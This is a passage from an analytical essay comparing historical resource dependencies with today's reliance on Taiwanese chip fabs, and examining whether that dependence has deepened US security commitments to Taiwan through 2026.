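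The cobalt market partly supports the analysts' calm. According to *Cobalt* (Barbera, 1982), the price rose from about $5.50 a pound in 1977 to $25 in 1979, although the fighting had stopped production only briefly. Companies were hoarding the metal, demand was high, and the American government had stopped selling from its stockpile. Users then switched to other materials, wasted less and recycled more, which cut American demand to an estimated 19% below what it would otherwise have been. By May 1982 the price had halved.

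Barbera calculated that even a tenfold rise in the price of cobalt would cost less than $2 billion in a $3 trillion economy. In peacetime, a loss that small would hardly have justified going to war, and a stockpile was a cheaper precaution against a wartime shortage. Western governments supported Mobutu until the end of the Cold War, which suggests that they cared more about rivalry with the Soviet Union than about cobalt.

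### Comparing the cases

| Resource | How concentrated supply was | How long replacement took | Threat to the source | Protection that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton from the American South | 75–80% of Britain's supply | New sources from 1862, but a severe shortage until at least 1864 | Union blockade and invasion | None |
| Chilean nitrate | Almost 80% of the world's nitrogen in the 1890s; over 50% in 1913 | About two years for Germany under blockade; until the 1930s for the world market | A German squadron in 1914 | The Royal Navy reopened the sea route; a defence pact came in 1947, for other reasons |
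| Southeast Asian rubber | 97% of American supply | About two years from 1942, and only in part | Japan, which seized the plantations | No public American guarantee; Britain defended Malaya after the war |
| Swedish iron ore shipped through Norway | Perhaps three-quarters of Germany's ore in 1940 | Partial relief within months, from French mines | Allied plans to seize the mines and block the route | Germany occupied Norway after a brief Allied defence; Sweden stayed neutral |
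| Congolese uranium and cobalt | Most of the uranium for the first American bombs; 57% of non-communist cobalt in 1979 | About fifteen years for uranium; cobalt users cut demand by a fifth within about two years | Soviet influence, and exiles based in Angola | Belgian colonial defence, then Moroccan, French and Belgian interventions |

No great power in these cases gave a supplier a guarantee because of the resource and then withdrew the guarantee once a substitute arrived. Britain still needed the Gulf's oil when it left the region. Substitution ruined much of Chile's nitrate industry, but Chile had no great-power protection to lose.

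A long monopoly seems to make buyers look for alternatives, but often too slowly. American officials knew for over a decade that their rubber supply was at risk and did little about it. The big efforts to replace cotton, nitrate and rubber came only after war had cut off the supply. By comparison, some chip production is moving out of Taiwan unusually early, before any war has interrupted it.

The cases differ most on whether a valuable resource makes its owner less safe. Peru and Bolivia lost their nitrate provinces, and Japan overran Malaya partly for its rubber and tin. Sweden kept its mines, probably because it was willing to sell to Germany, and Germany would have gained little by fighting for ore it could buy.

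These cases also don't show that greater need brings more protection. Britain suffered badly from the loss of cotton but stayed out of the American Civil War, while France and Belgium sent troops to Zaire when the danger to Western cobalt supplies was fairly small. The likely risks and difficulty of fighting explain this better than need does. Helping the Confederacy could have led Britain into war with the Union and lost it Canada. In Zaire's Shaba province, fewer than 2,000 paratroopers were enough to retake a town from lightly armed exiles.

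## How do chips and other computing inputs differ from oil as things to defend?

Buyers who lose one country's oil can usually buy another's, but if a leading-edge chip fab closes, its customers may wait years for a replacement. Companies can choose where to build fabs, whereas oil can only be extracted where it is found. The table below compares oil with the main compute inputs on the features that determine whether military protection can keep a supply available.

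| | Can production move? | Would it work after capture? | Is it cheap to destroy? | Can buyers stockpile it? | How long would replacement take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | No | Often | Yes, but repairs can be quick | Yes, for months of use | Weeks or months, from other producers |
| Fabs | Yes, over several years | Not for long without foreign suppliers | Yes, and recovery is slow | Hardly, for leading-edge chips | Two to five years for Taiwan's capacity |
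| Critical minerals | Refining can, mining can't | Usually | Refineries are, ore bodies aren't | Yes, cheaply | Years for a refinery, often over a decade for a mine |
| Electricity | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Only for hours, though fuel keeps | Days for a power line, years for a large plant |
| Data centres | Yes | Probably, for a while | Yes | The installed chips are themselves a stock | Months to about two years, if chips are available |

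### Building somewhere else

Oilfields and ore deposits are fixed in place, but refining can be relocated, as the new rare earth plants in the United States and Malaysia show. Power stations and data centres are even easier to relocate. In 2024 the AI company xAI said it had brought a large data centre in Memphis into service in 122 days, using an old factory building.

Fabs take much longer to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) studied 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's average was 642.

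VerWey's figures leave out permits and planning. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, included them and said that a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months, while American fabs need 38 months before they can start making chips, Semiconductor Digest reported. Blaschitz was promoting a planning method that Exyte sells, but VerWey's independent data also show a wide gap.

A fab's equipment costs more than its building, accounting for over 80% of the capital cost, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. Engineers must also install the machines and adjust them until most of the chips work.

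TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about four and a half years to go from the project's announcement in May 2020 to high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024. A shortage of skilled workers was one cause of delay. Gordon (2023) reported in *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers* that the chairman was considering flying in engineers from Taiwan.

TSMC committed to a second Arizona fab in December 2022 and finished the building in 2025. It planned to start moving equipment in during the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Volume production should follow in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026), nearly five years after the commitment. TSMC now hopes to build each new American fab in about two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building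 in the US*.

Replacing all of Taiwan's chip output would be a far bigger job. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough capacity, on optimistic assumptions about tools, permits and workers. Arizona's record makes five years more believable than two. An emergency might speed up permits, but every country would be ordering the same machines at once.

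### Whether a captured fab could run

An invader can often use captured oilfields. Dutch engineers wrecked many wells in the East Indies before Japanese troops arrived in 1942, yet by 1943 Japan had restored output to roughly three-quarters of its pre-war level. Japan managed this because it had its own oil engineers and could repair or replace most of the equipment.

A leading-edge fab depends on a continuing supply of foreign goods and services. A large fab contains about 2,000 machines. The most important ones come from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and their manufacturers also supply the spare parts and much of the maintenance. Many of the fab's chemicals and gases have a short shelf life, as VerWey notes, so whoever seized the fab couldn't run it for long on stored supplies. The fab also needs software updates and orders from chip designers such as Nvidia. China could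 send designs from its own companies, but it could not quickly replace the foreign machines.

The staff would be nearby, since SemiAnalysis reports that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, but they might not stay. In one of the RAND scenarios, Taiwan agrees to unify with China, many of its engineers leave, and foreign firms stop sharing their technology. Analysts in the scenario then doubt that China can keep up production. The RAND researchers invented these events for the scenario, so they are an informed guess rather than a finding.

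RAND ran the scenarios as a game with people from Congress, the executive branch and companies that use chips. The government players wanted to restrict dealings with a Chinese-controlled TSMC, but the industry players wanted to keep buying from it and thought Washington's restrictions would endanger their business more than Chinese ownership would.

A captured fab would stop soon only if foreign suppliers cut it off, and their customers would press them not to. Governments would probably insist on a cut-off after an invasion, in which Americans might have died, but they might not after a bloodless takeover. The evidence is indirect because nobody has ever captured a leading-edge fab. Several American writers have proposed disabling Taiwan's fabs before China could take them, which would be unnecessary if the fabs were certain to stop anyway.

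Mines are usually easier for a conqueror to run, as Germany found with the iron mines of Lorraine. Power stations vary in how easily a conqueror can run them. Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant largely intact in March 2022, but its last working reactor stopped supplying the grid that September. A captured data centre would need only power, cooling and some spare parts to keep its chips running, though the owner might be able to erase the software or lock the machines from abroad.

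### Damage and recovery

Oil facilities are easy to hit but can recover quickly, as Saudi Arabia's did after the 2019 attack on Abqaiq. In the worst modern case, Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti wells in early 1991, and firefighters needed until November to put them all out.

Fabs can shut down for weeks without being attacked. A power failure in Texas in February 2021 shut chip factories owned by Samsung, NXP and Infineon for several weeks and cost Samsung alone over $270 million. The machines are also extremely sensitive to vibration. An attacker could stop a fab by cutting off its water or power, since a modern one uses about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. In the second RAND scenario, China stops Taiwan's chip production just by reducing the island's fuel imports.

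Armed protection can do less for chip supplies than for oil. The US Navy could escort a tanker through a war zone, and the oil would still be usable on arrival. A navy that broke a blockade of Taiwan might reach fabs that had been idle for weeks or stood beside bombed airfields. In a report reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), Bloomberg Economics estimated that intact but idle fabs could take months to restart exports. It also thought that damage to fabs might be unavoidable in a war because military targets in Taiwan are close to industry.

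Data centres are also large, fragile buildings, and Iran's war with the United States has already exposed those in the Gulf to attack. But losing one site matters less than losing a chip fab. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, or about half a percent each on average.

### Reserves that run out and chips that stay

Oil must be replaced continually because burning it uses it up. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A country that lost all its foreign oil would use up that reserve in about three months, or in six months if it lost half.

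Governments can't prepare for a chip shortage the way they prepare for an oil shortage. Players in the RAND game suggested a stockpile, but Martin and colleagues called this unrealistic for advanced chips because companies design each one for a specific purpose. A stockpile of phone processors would not help a company that makes network equipment. Minerals are much easier to store. Nobody can store electricity in bulk for long, but governments can store fuel to generate it.

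The chips in a data centre keep working when deliveries stop, so the owner loses growth first and existing capacity only slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. The next table applies that rate to an owner who starts with 100 units of compute. It also uses an invented failure rate of a tenth of the chips each year.

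| Years after deliveries stop | Compute with normal growth | Compute with no new chips | Share of what the owner would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 260 | 90 | 35% |
| 2 | 676 | 81 | 12% |
| 3 | 1,758 | 73 | 4% |

After two years the owner can still do four-fifths of what it did before. Even if 30% of the chips failed each year, 49% would still work by then. An importer without oil would have been in severe trouble much sooner. The growth rate of the stock matters more than the failure rate, but that growth may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so growth has already slowed a little.

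How much the lost growth matters depends on whether rivals lose it too. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American owners had roughly fourteen times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. If the American firms received no new chips while the Chinese stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, China would draw level in about two and a half years, assuming the same failure rate. If the Chinese stock grew 50% a year instead, it would take just over five years. If the loss of Taiwan stopped new supply to both countries, the American lead would barely change.

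In AI, losing Taiwan's fabs would mainly weaken a country relative to rivals that could still make chips. It would also hurt companies that had borrowed heavily in expectation of growth, along with their lenders.

### Who would run out

Makers of phones and cars are in the same position as oil importers because every new product needs new chips. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to exhaust chip stocks within weeks. In a war, Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, and worldwide smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% once shops had sold their existing stock. Personal computer revenue would fall less, by 30 to 40%, because Intel supplies most of the processors and makes many of them itself.

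Carmakers get about 18% of their chips from Taiwan, but they usually can't sell a car that is missing even one chip. According to the report, up to 1.9 million vehicles are at risk in 2026 at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen alone, and the number should fall to about 1 million by 2030 as new fabs open in the United States and Europe.

It is harder to judge how a chip shortage would affect weapons production. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* reported that Taiwan and South Korea had all the world's capacity for mass-producing chips below 7 nanometres in 2023, and warned that this left American military supply vulnerable. Production of such chips has since begun in Arizona. Many weapons use older chips, which have more suppliers, and armed forces buy few chips compared with phone makers. A government could also put military orders first, and players in the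 RAND game expected it to take over the distribution of scarce chips. Shortages of particular military parts are quite plausible, but a general collapse in arms production is less so.

### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost

The best-known estimates measure different events. The RAND study was a game rather than an economic model, so it gives no total, but its researchers thought that losing all of Taiwan's chip output would probably cause a long global depression. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* reports that the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a year-long blockade would cost the industries that use Taiwan's chips about $1.6 trillion. That figure gives little indication of the effects on everyone else.

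In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion, in an analysis carried by The Columbian. Bloomberg's February 2026 update raised the estimate to $10.6 trillion. Both figures include damage from lost chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets, although people often quote the war estimate as the cost of losing the chips alone. The blockade estimate is closer to that cost, because it is for a scenario without fighting and most of the loss comes from chips.

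| First-year fall in GDP | Blockade | War between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |

These numbers depend on some rough assumptions. The model assumes that output falls in line with the supply of chips, so a blockade cuts production of advanced electronics by 60% and of cars and home electronics by 30%. It puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic chips at 62%, well below the roughly 90% that others give for the newest kinds, so the loss could be greater. If all production that needs chips stopped, the cost of a war would exceed 15% of world GDP. The loss could also be smaller, because the blockade in the model lasts a full year and Bloomberg Economics thinks a real one would end much sooner.

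The United States loses about twice as much in the war as in the blockade, not counting deaths. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, concludes that the costs and risks of a war between great powers outweigh the danger of losing chip supplies. These figures support its case against fighting a war for the chips. The case against promising to fight is weaker, because a promise that deterred China would avoid both losses.

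### Is compute "the new oil"?

The declaration that launched Pax Silica opens by claiming that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel, and that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds some truth in the comparison, because compute and oil both require huge investments, are subject to export controls, and serve armies as well as civilian economies.

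CSIS also points out that a state can seize control of oil at a single place, while compute relies on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. CSIS concludes that nobody could impose an embargo on compute like the 1973 oil embargo, though a state could still apply more limited pressure.

The stages of chip production depend on each other, which makes blackmail harder but accidents and wars more dangerous. Oil producers are substitutes for one another, so losing one of ten equal exporters removes a tenth of the supply. In chip production, losing the only supplier of one stage can stop the rest. If five such stages each had an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be almost 10%.

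Another difference is that the machines, memory and designs behind AI chips come mostly from the United States or its treaty allies, unlike the Gulf's oil. Growing dependence on them therefore gives Washington little reason to offer new security guarantees, though it may make existing ones harder to abandon. Anyone who seized Taiwan's fabs would also need help from America's allies to run them, whereas someone who seized an oilfield would not.

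### How the differences affect the case for protection

Taiwan's fabs are more worth protecting than most oilfields because they are slow to replace and there are no useful stockpiles of chips. Both factors raise L, the loss if the supply fails, in the test of when protection is worthwhile. Minerals are less worth protecting because a stockpile costs so little. A great power has almost no reason to defend another country for its electricity, except where the great power's own data centres use it.

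Because fabs are so fragile, most of the benefit of protecting them has to come from deterring an attack. If one came, American forces might save Taiwan's government but not its chip supply. A guarantor interested only in the chips would then have less reason to fight than before the attack. Its dependence on them could even become a reason to give in. In the RAND game, which ruled out military action, one of the remaining options was to stop supporting Taiwan so that its fabs could reopen under Chinese control.

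Martin and colleagues concluded that moving some production out of Taiwan would make the United States and its allies more willing to support the island, because they could do so without risking a depression. In the earlier example, onshoring had the opposite effect and removed the reason for protection. Both effects are real, but they apply at different times. New fabs in Arizona reduce what the United States gains by deterring an attack on Taiwan before a war starts, but they also reduce what it would lose by standing firm once a crisis has begun.

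## Has dependence on its chips made the United States more committed to Taiwan?

The United States has probably never needed Taiwan's chips more than it does in 2026, yet its legal commitment to the island is still the one Congress wrote in 1979. Washington has responded to its dependence mainly by pressing Taiwanese companies to build chip factories in America. It has not promised to defend Taiwan, and for much of 2026 President Trump held back a record arms package for the island.

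### A commitment older than the chips

The United States made its strongest promise to Taiwan when the island exported mostly sugar and rice. A defence pact that took effect in 1955 obliged the United States to act if China attacked. President Carter decided to end the pact when he recognised the government in Beijing, and it lapsed at the start of 1980.

Many members of Congress thought Carter had left Taiwan too exposed, so they passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979. The act declares that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including a boycott or an embargo, would be "of grave concern to the United States". It requires the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs for its defence, and to keep the capacity to resist force against the island. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress and decide with it how to respond, but the law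 does not require them to fight.

American presidents hope strategic ambiguity will deter China from attacking Taiwan without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence in the expectation of an American rescue.

TSMC was founded in 1987, after the United States had signed a defense treaty with Taiwan and passed the Taiwan Relations Act. In March 1996, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, the most dramatic show of American support for Taiwan in decades. TSMC was then well behind Intel in manufacturing technology and took the lead only around 2018. All of this support therefore came before anyone depended on Taiwan for leading-edge chips.

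The commitment grew a little after that. President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, though his staff insisted each time that policy had not changed. In December 2022 Congress authorised grants of up to $2 billion a year for Taiwan to buy American weapons, which it had previously paid for itself. But Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and China had held large military exercises around Taiwan that August, and those events explain the grants at least as well as chips do.

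Congress spent far more on reducing American dependence on Taiwan's chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided almost $53 billion to expand the American chip industry.

Chips have since become an official reason for US concern about Taiwan. Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2025 says that Taiwan gets attention "partly because of Taiwan's dominance of semiconductor production, but mostly because" the island's position gives access to the western Pacific and separates Northeast from Southeast Asia. Neither the 2017 nor the 2022 strategy gave chips as a reason for concern about Taiwan.

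### Asking for the fabs

In an interview on 28 September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips America needs. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied three days later that her negotiators had never agreed to a 50-50 split and would not.

Lutnick presented the proposal as good for Taiwan's defence. He asked how the United States could get the chips it needed to protect Taiwan if Taiwan made 95% of them. Denny Roy of the East-West Center, writing in Asia Times, thought this made little sense because a Tomahawk missile takes two years to build and a destroyer five. Losing Taiwan's chips would limit the weapons the United States could field later, but would not stop it from fighting at once. Lutnick's argument is stronger if it concerns a long war, or economic damage that might make a president hesitate to defend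 Taiwan. The RAND researchers similarly concluded that moving some production out of Taiwan would make the United States more willing to support it.

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal in January 2026 that included no promise about defence. Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit to support such investment. In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Companies that build fabs in America can also import chips free of any special chip tariff, up to a limit proportional to the capacity they are building.

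American officials also set a 40% target, but accounts differ on what it covers. One article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes it as producing enough advanced chips in the United States to meet 40% of American demand by the end of Trump's term. Another Stimson article describes it as moving 40% of chip manufacturing to the United States by 2028. If that means 40% of Taiwan's manufacturing, the target is much larger, since Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world. Taiwan's government called moving 40% of its capacity impossible.

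In July TSMC said it would invest a further $100 billion in the United States, bringing its plans for Arizona to $265 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). That total probably overlaps with the $250 billion in the trade deal, because TSMC's spending can count towards the deal. Despite the pledge, Lutnick kept up the pressure around the start of September, saying that tariffs were coming for chip companies that did not manufacture in the United States.

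Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese chip packaging company ASE, called moving to the United States the right thing to do politically and said he didn't think companies had a choice. In 2025, Taiwan's former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of "selling TSMC" as a protection fee. The US government never said what protection, if any, Taiwan would get in return.

### Arms approved and arms withheld

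In December 2025 the United States approved a record $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). That sale is going ahead, but a further package worth about $14 billion is held up. The delayed package includes Patriot missiles, a radar that covers every direction and an automated command system, all of which Taiwan wants for a new air defence network.

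The United States paused the $14 billion sale after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Trump said after the summit that he was undecided, Blanchard and Lee (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*. He also said arms sales to Taiwan could be a bargaining chip with China.

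Using the sale this way fits badly with the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires the president and Congress to decide what to sell "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". Trump also said he had discussed arms sales with Xi. One of the Six Assurances President Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982 was that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales.

American officials tried to limit the damage. In June, Michael DeSombre, a senior diplomat, gave no date for the arms sale but said Trump supported the Six Assurances (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters only that "we're looking at that" (Taipei Times, 2026, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*). He also said he was willing to talk to Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, which would have broken with American practice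 since 1979.

Reports conflict about what Congress has done with the Taiwan arms package. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Congress approved it in January. But Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026) reports that in August the Republican congressman Michael McCaul still expected Trump to submit it to Congress soon. The reports probably describe different steps, since leaders of the relevant committees usually review a large sale informally before the administration formally notifies Congress.

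Besides politics, a limited supply of weapons may also be causing the delay. In May officials were checking whether the United States had enough weapons for its war with Iran. Wu and Lai (2026), in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, quote Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert, who blames limited production of missiles that American forces are also using against Iran. They add that some of the stalled packages have been waiting since before Trump took office.

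Taiwan is also still waiting for almost $30 billion of weapons it has ordered. It received the first two of its 66 new F-16V fighters in October 2026 and three more in November, though all 66 were due in 2024. That backlog probably matters more for Taiwan's defence in the next year or two than a package of weapons that no factory has started to build.

The pause is still some evidence against the theory that dependence on chips brings protection. The AI boom made Taiwan's chips more valuable to the United States in 2026, but Trump delayed the sale of arms that would help defend them. Approving the sale could have endangered his trade truce with China, which had suspended some of its restrictions on mineral exports. American dependence on Chinese minerals may therefore have weakened support for Taiwan even as dependence on Taiwanese chips gave a reason to strengthen it.

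Other military cooperation has continued. Over the summer the unofficial American embassy in Taipei published a photograph of the American and Taiwanese coast guards on a joint patrol, although Washington rarely acknowledges such contacts.

### What Trump and Xi said about Taiwan

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Many of the statements about Taiwan that the press reported from these meetings come from Chinese accounts, including those of the state news agency, Xinhua.

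| Statement | Meeting | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Xi: mishandling Taiwan could bring the two countries into conflict | May | Widely reported |
| Trump: undecided on the $14 billion arms package | May | Trump in public |
| Xi: the United States should "oppose" Taiwan's independence | September | Chinese accounts only |
| Trump: the leaders did not spend much time on Taiwan | September | Trump in public |
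| Xi: the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan | November | Chinese accounts only |
| Trump: the United States does not support Taiwan's independence | November | Chinese accounts only, and Taiwan disputes it |

The September request was Xi's first public call for the United States to "oppose" independence, according to Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*. The established American wording is that the United States does not "support" it. That wording leaves the choice to Taiwan and China, while opposing independence would put the United States against one of the choices Taiwan might make. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official now at Bloomberg Economics, told Gan and Jiang that China would use a change of wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

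Trump did not publicly accept the request. He told reporters that Xi "understands very much how I feel" but did not say what he felt, according to *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026). The White House summary of the visit did not mention Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). The American ambassador to China, David Perdue, said that policy, including the Taiwan Relations Act, had not changed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*.

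In November, Xinhua reported that Trump had told Xi the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, said initial checks had found the report untrue and that the Americans should explain what was said, according to *特朗普明确表态不支持“台独”，引发岛内震动* by 张 and 郭 (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

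A Chinese academic quoted by 张 and 郭 called this the first time Trump had clearly taken that position. Even if Trump did say it, the policy was old, since Clinton said the same in Shanghai in 1998. The Korean report *美, 시진핑 '대만 독립 반대' 요구에도 기존 정책 유지* (정, 2026) says that Perdue had repeated it on American television in September and added that the United States opposed Chinese coercion.

China's account of the November meeting did not mention arms sales, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). By early December the United States had neither adopted the wording Xi wanted nor released the weapons he objected to. Taiwan had kept its formal position, but its most important arms order depended on one man's decision.

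### Do the chips tie Washington to Taiwan?

The Stimson Center argues that chips do tie the United States to Taiwan, and that AI strengthens the tie. American companies are spending heavily on AI, and fabs in Arizona can't expand quickly enough to supply them. Demand for chips may grow faster than American production, so the United States could need more from Taiwan even as Taiwan's share of production falls. For example, if the world's leading-edge output doubled while America's share rose from almost nothing to 15%, and Taiwan made all the rest, Taiwan's output would still rise by 70%. Closer work between American designers and Taiwanese manufacturers would also give more American companies a reason to care about the island.

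This is good evidence of an American interest in Taiwan, but a company that needs Taiwan's chips can lobby for factory subsidies in Arizona as easily as for warships in the Taiwan Strait. In 2025 and 2026, the government pursued its interest in the chips mostly by moving their production out of Taiwan.

Many Taiwanese fear that the United States will "hollow out" Taiwan by taking its chip industry and then abandon it, according to David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations in *Trump's Trade Policy Feeds Taiwan's Growing U.S. Skepticism*. They expect other countries to lose interest in defending the island once chips are available elsewhere. Trump has encouraged the fear by accusing Taiwan of stealing the American chip industry and by remarking on how close the island is to China.

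Sacks does not think American interest in Taiwan is based on chips, and points out that it is older than semiconductors. He worries that the fear of American abandonment could be harmful even if it is mistaken. Taiwanese people who expect to be abandoned may decide to negotiate with China while they still have some leverage, and may refuse to pay for defence. China may then increase its pressure because it expects less resistance.

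Some polls suggest that Taiwanese people have lost trust in the United States. Sacks cites one in which 60% of respondents did not consider the United States trustworthy, up about ten points in a year, and another in which negative views of the United States rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But Taiwanese expectations about a war don't seem to have changed much. For five years, about half of respondents in polls by a government-funded institute in Taipei have said they expect American troops to come if China invades. Taiwan has also promised to raise its defence spending to 5% of GDP, and its parliament passed a $25 billion defence bill in May 2026.

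Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities has almost the opposite worry, that TSMC's American fabs could draw the United States into a war. In *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he argues that the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. He welcomes the fabs but argues that protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan could not justify fighting China, which has nuclear weapons and cares far more about the island than most Americans do.

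The fragility of the fabs supports Goldstein's argument against fighting for them once a war has begun. It is a weaker argument against promising to defend Taiwan in order to prevent a war, or against defending Taiwan for other reasons.

The Arizona fabs could at first increase the pressure on the United States to defend Taiwan, and later reduce its dependence on the island. For several years the fabs will rely on engineers, research and packaging in Taiwan, so their owners and customers will want the island kept safe. That reliance should weaken as the American industry matures. Neither effect has yet appeared in what Washington has promised.

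Roy seems to offer the best way to decide between these views. If American leaders consider Taiwan strategically important for other reasons, its chips add to the case for defending it. If they don't, the chips are a separate supply problem, which they might solve without defending Taiwan. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, said in 2023 that the United States should destroy TSMC's plants if China took the island. He wanted to keep the chips from China, and destroying the plants would do that without saving Taiwan.

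Roy doubts that Trump shares the older view of Taiwan as central to American leadership in Asia, but the National Security Strategy suggests that at least part of his administration does. Trump's decisions about weapons are better evidence of his intentions than a strategy document, though they have been mixed, with a record sale in December 2025 and a pause five months later.

### A promise with an expiry date

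In August 2023, Vivek Ramaswamy, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, proposed a clear US commitment to defend Taiwan until the United States could make the chips it needed at home, which he expected to achieve by 2028. He said the commitment would change after that, and later explained that he would return to strategic ambiguity.

His plan closely follows the cost-benefit test for protection, since the promise would last only as long as the dependence. It would have improved Taiwan's position at first, because no president since 1979 has made a formal promise to fight. The plan might even have made the promise more believable for a few years by giving Americans a concrete reason to keep it.

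But announcing the end date would give China an incentive to wait until the promise expired. It would also give Taiwan an incentive to delay transferring its technology, which would keep the United States dependent for longer. Other American allies might also wonder how long they would remain useful.

Ramaswamy left the race in January 2024 after finishing fourth in the Iowa caucuses, and neither Biden nor Trump adopted his plan. Roy sees Lutnick's 50-50 proposal as a milder version of it, but Lutnick did not offer Taiwan the temporary guarantee that Ramaswamy had.

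### How much will have moved by 2030?

In May 2026 Stimson counted only one fab operating in Arizona, out of six then planned, and one fab does not make the United States independent of Taiwan's chips. By November Goldstein cited a press report of ten planned plants. Forecasts of the American share vary widely because they measure different things.

Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, predicted in January 2026 that the United States would have 15% of the two countries' combined capacity for chips of 5 nanometres and below in 2030, and 20% in 2036. He had a reason to reassure Taiwanese voters, and TSMC has since expanded its plans. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for the American industry, and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States would have 28% of world capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity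 at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be in Arizona. Sacks cites a forecast of 14% by 2032, but that covers chips of every kind.

| Forecast | Chips covered | American share | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung | 5 nanometres and below, Taiwan and the United States only | 15% | 2030 |
| Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group | Below 10 nanometres, worldwide | 28% | 2032 |
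| TSMC | 2 nanometres and below, TSMC only | About 30% | When the Arizona site planned in 2025 is complete |
| Sacks | All chips, worldwide | 14% | 2032 |

Even if American fabs made 15 to 30 of every 100 leading-edge chips, losing Taiwan would cut off between 60% and 80% of those that American companies buy. This estimate assumes that North American customers, who provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, also buy 75 of every 100 leading-edge chips, and that American fabs sell only to them. Fabs making 15 would then meet a fifth of the demand, and fabs making 30 would meet two-fifths, which matches the less demanding version of the Trump administration's target. On these figures, it would make little sense for the United States to abandon Taiwan by 2030 on the ground that it no longer needed Taiwanese chips.

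A government might, however, care mainly about chips for weapons and AI, and leave phone makers to find their own. The largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of leading-edge logic in 2025, so a 15% American share of production would have covered their needs if the government had given them first claim on it. AI's share of demand is likely to be much higher by 2030, and Taiwan may still package most AI chips. But the United States could still be able to supply its most important users well before it can supply everyone.

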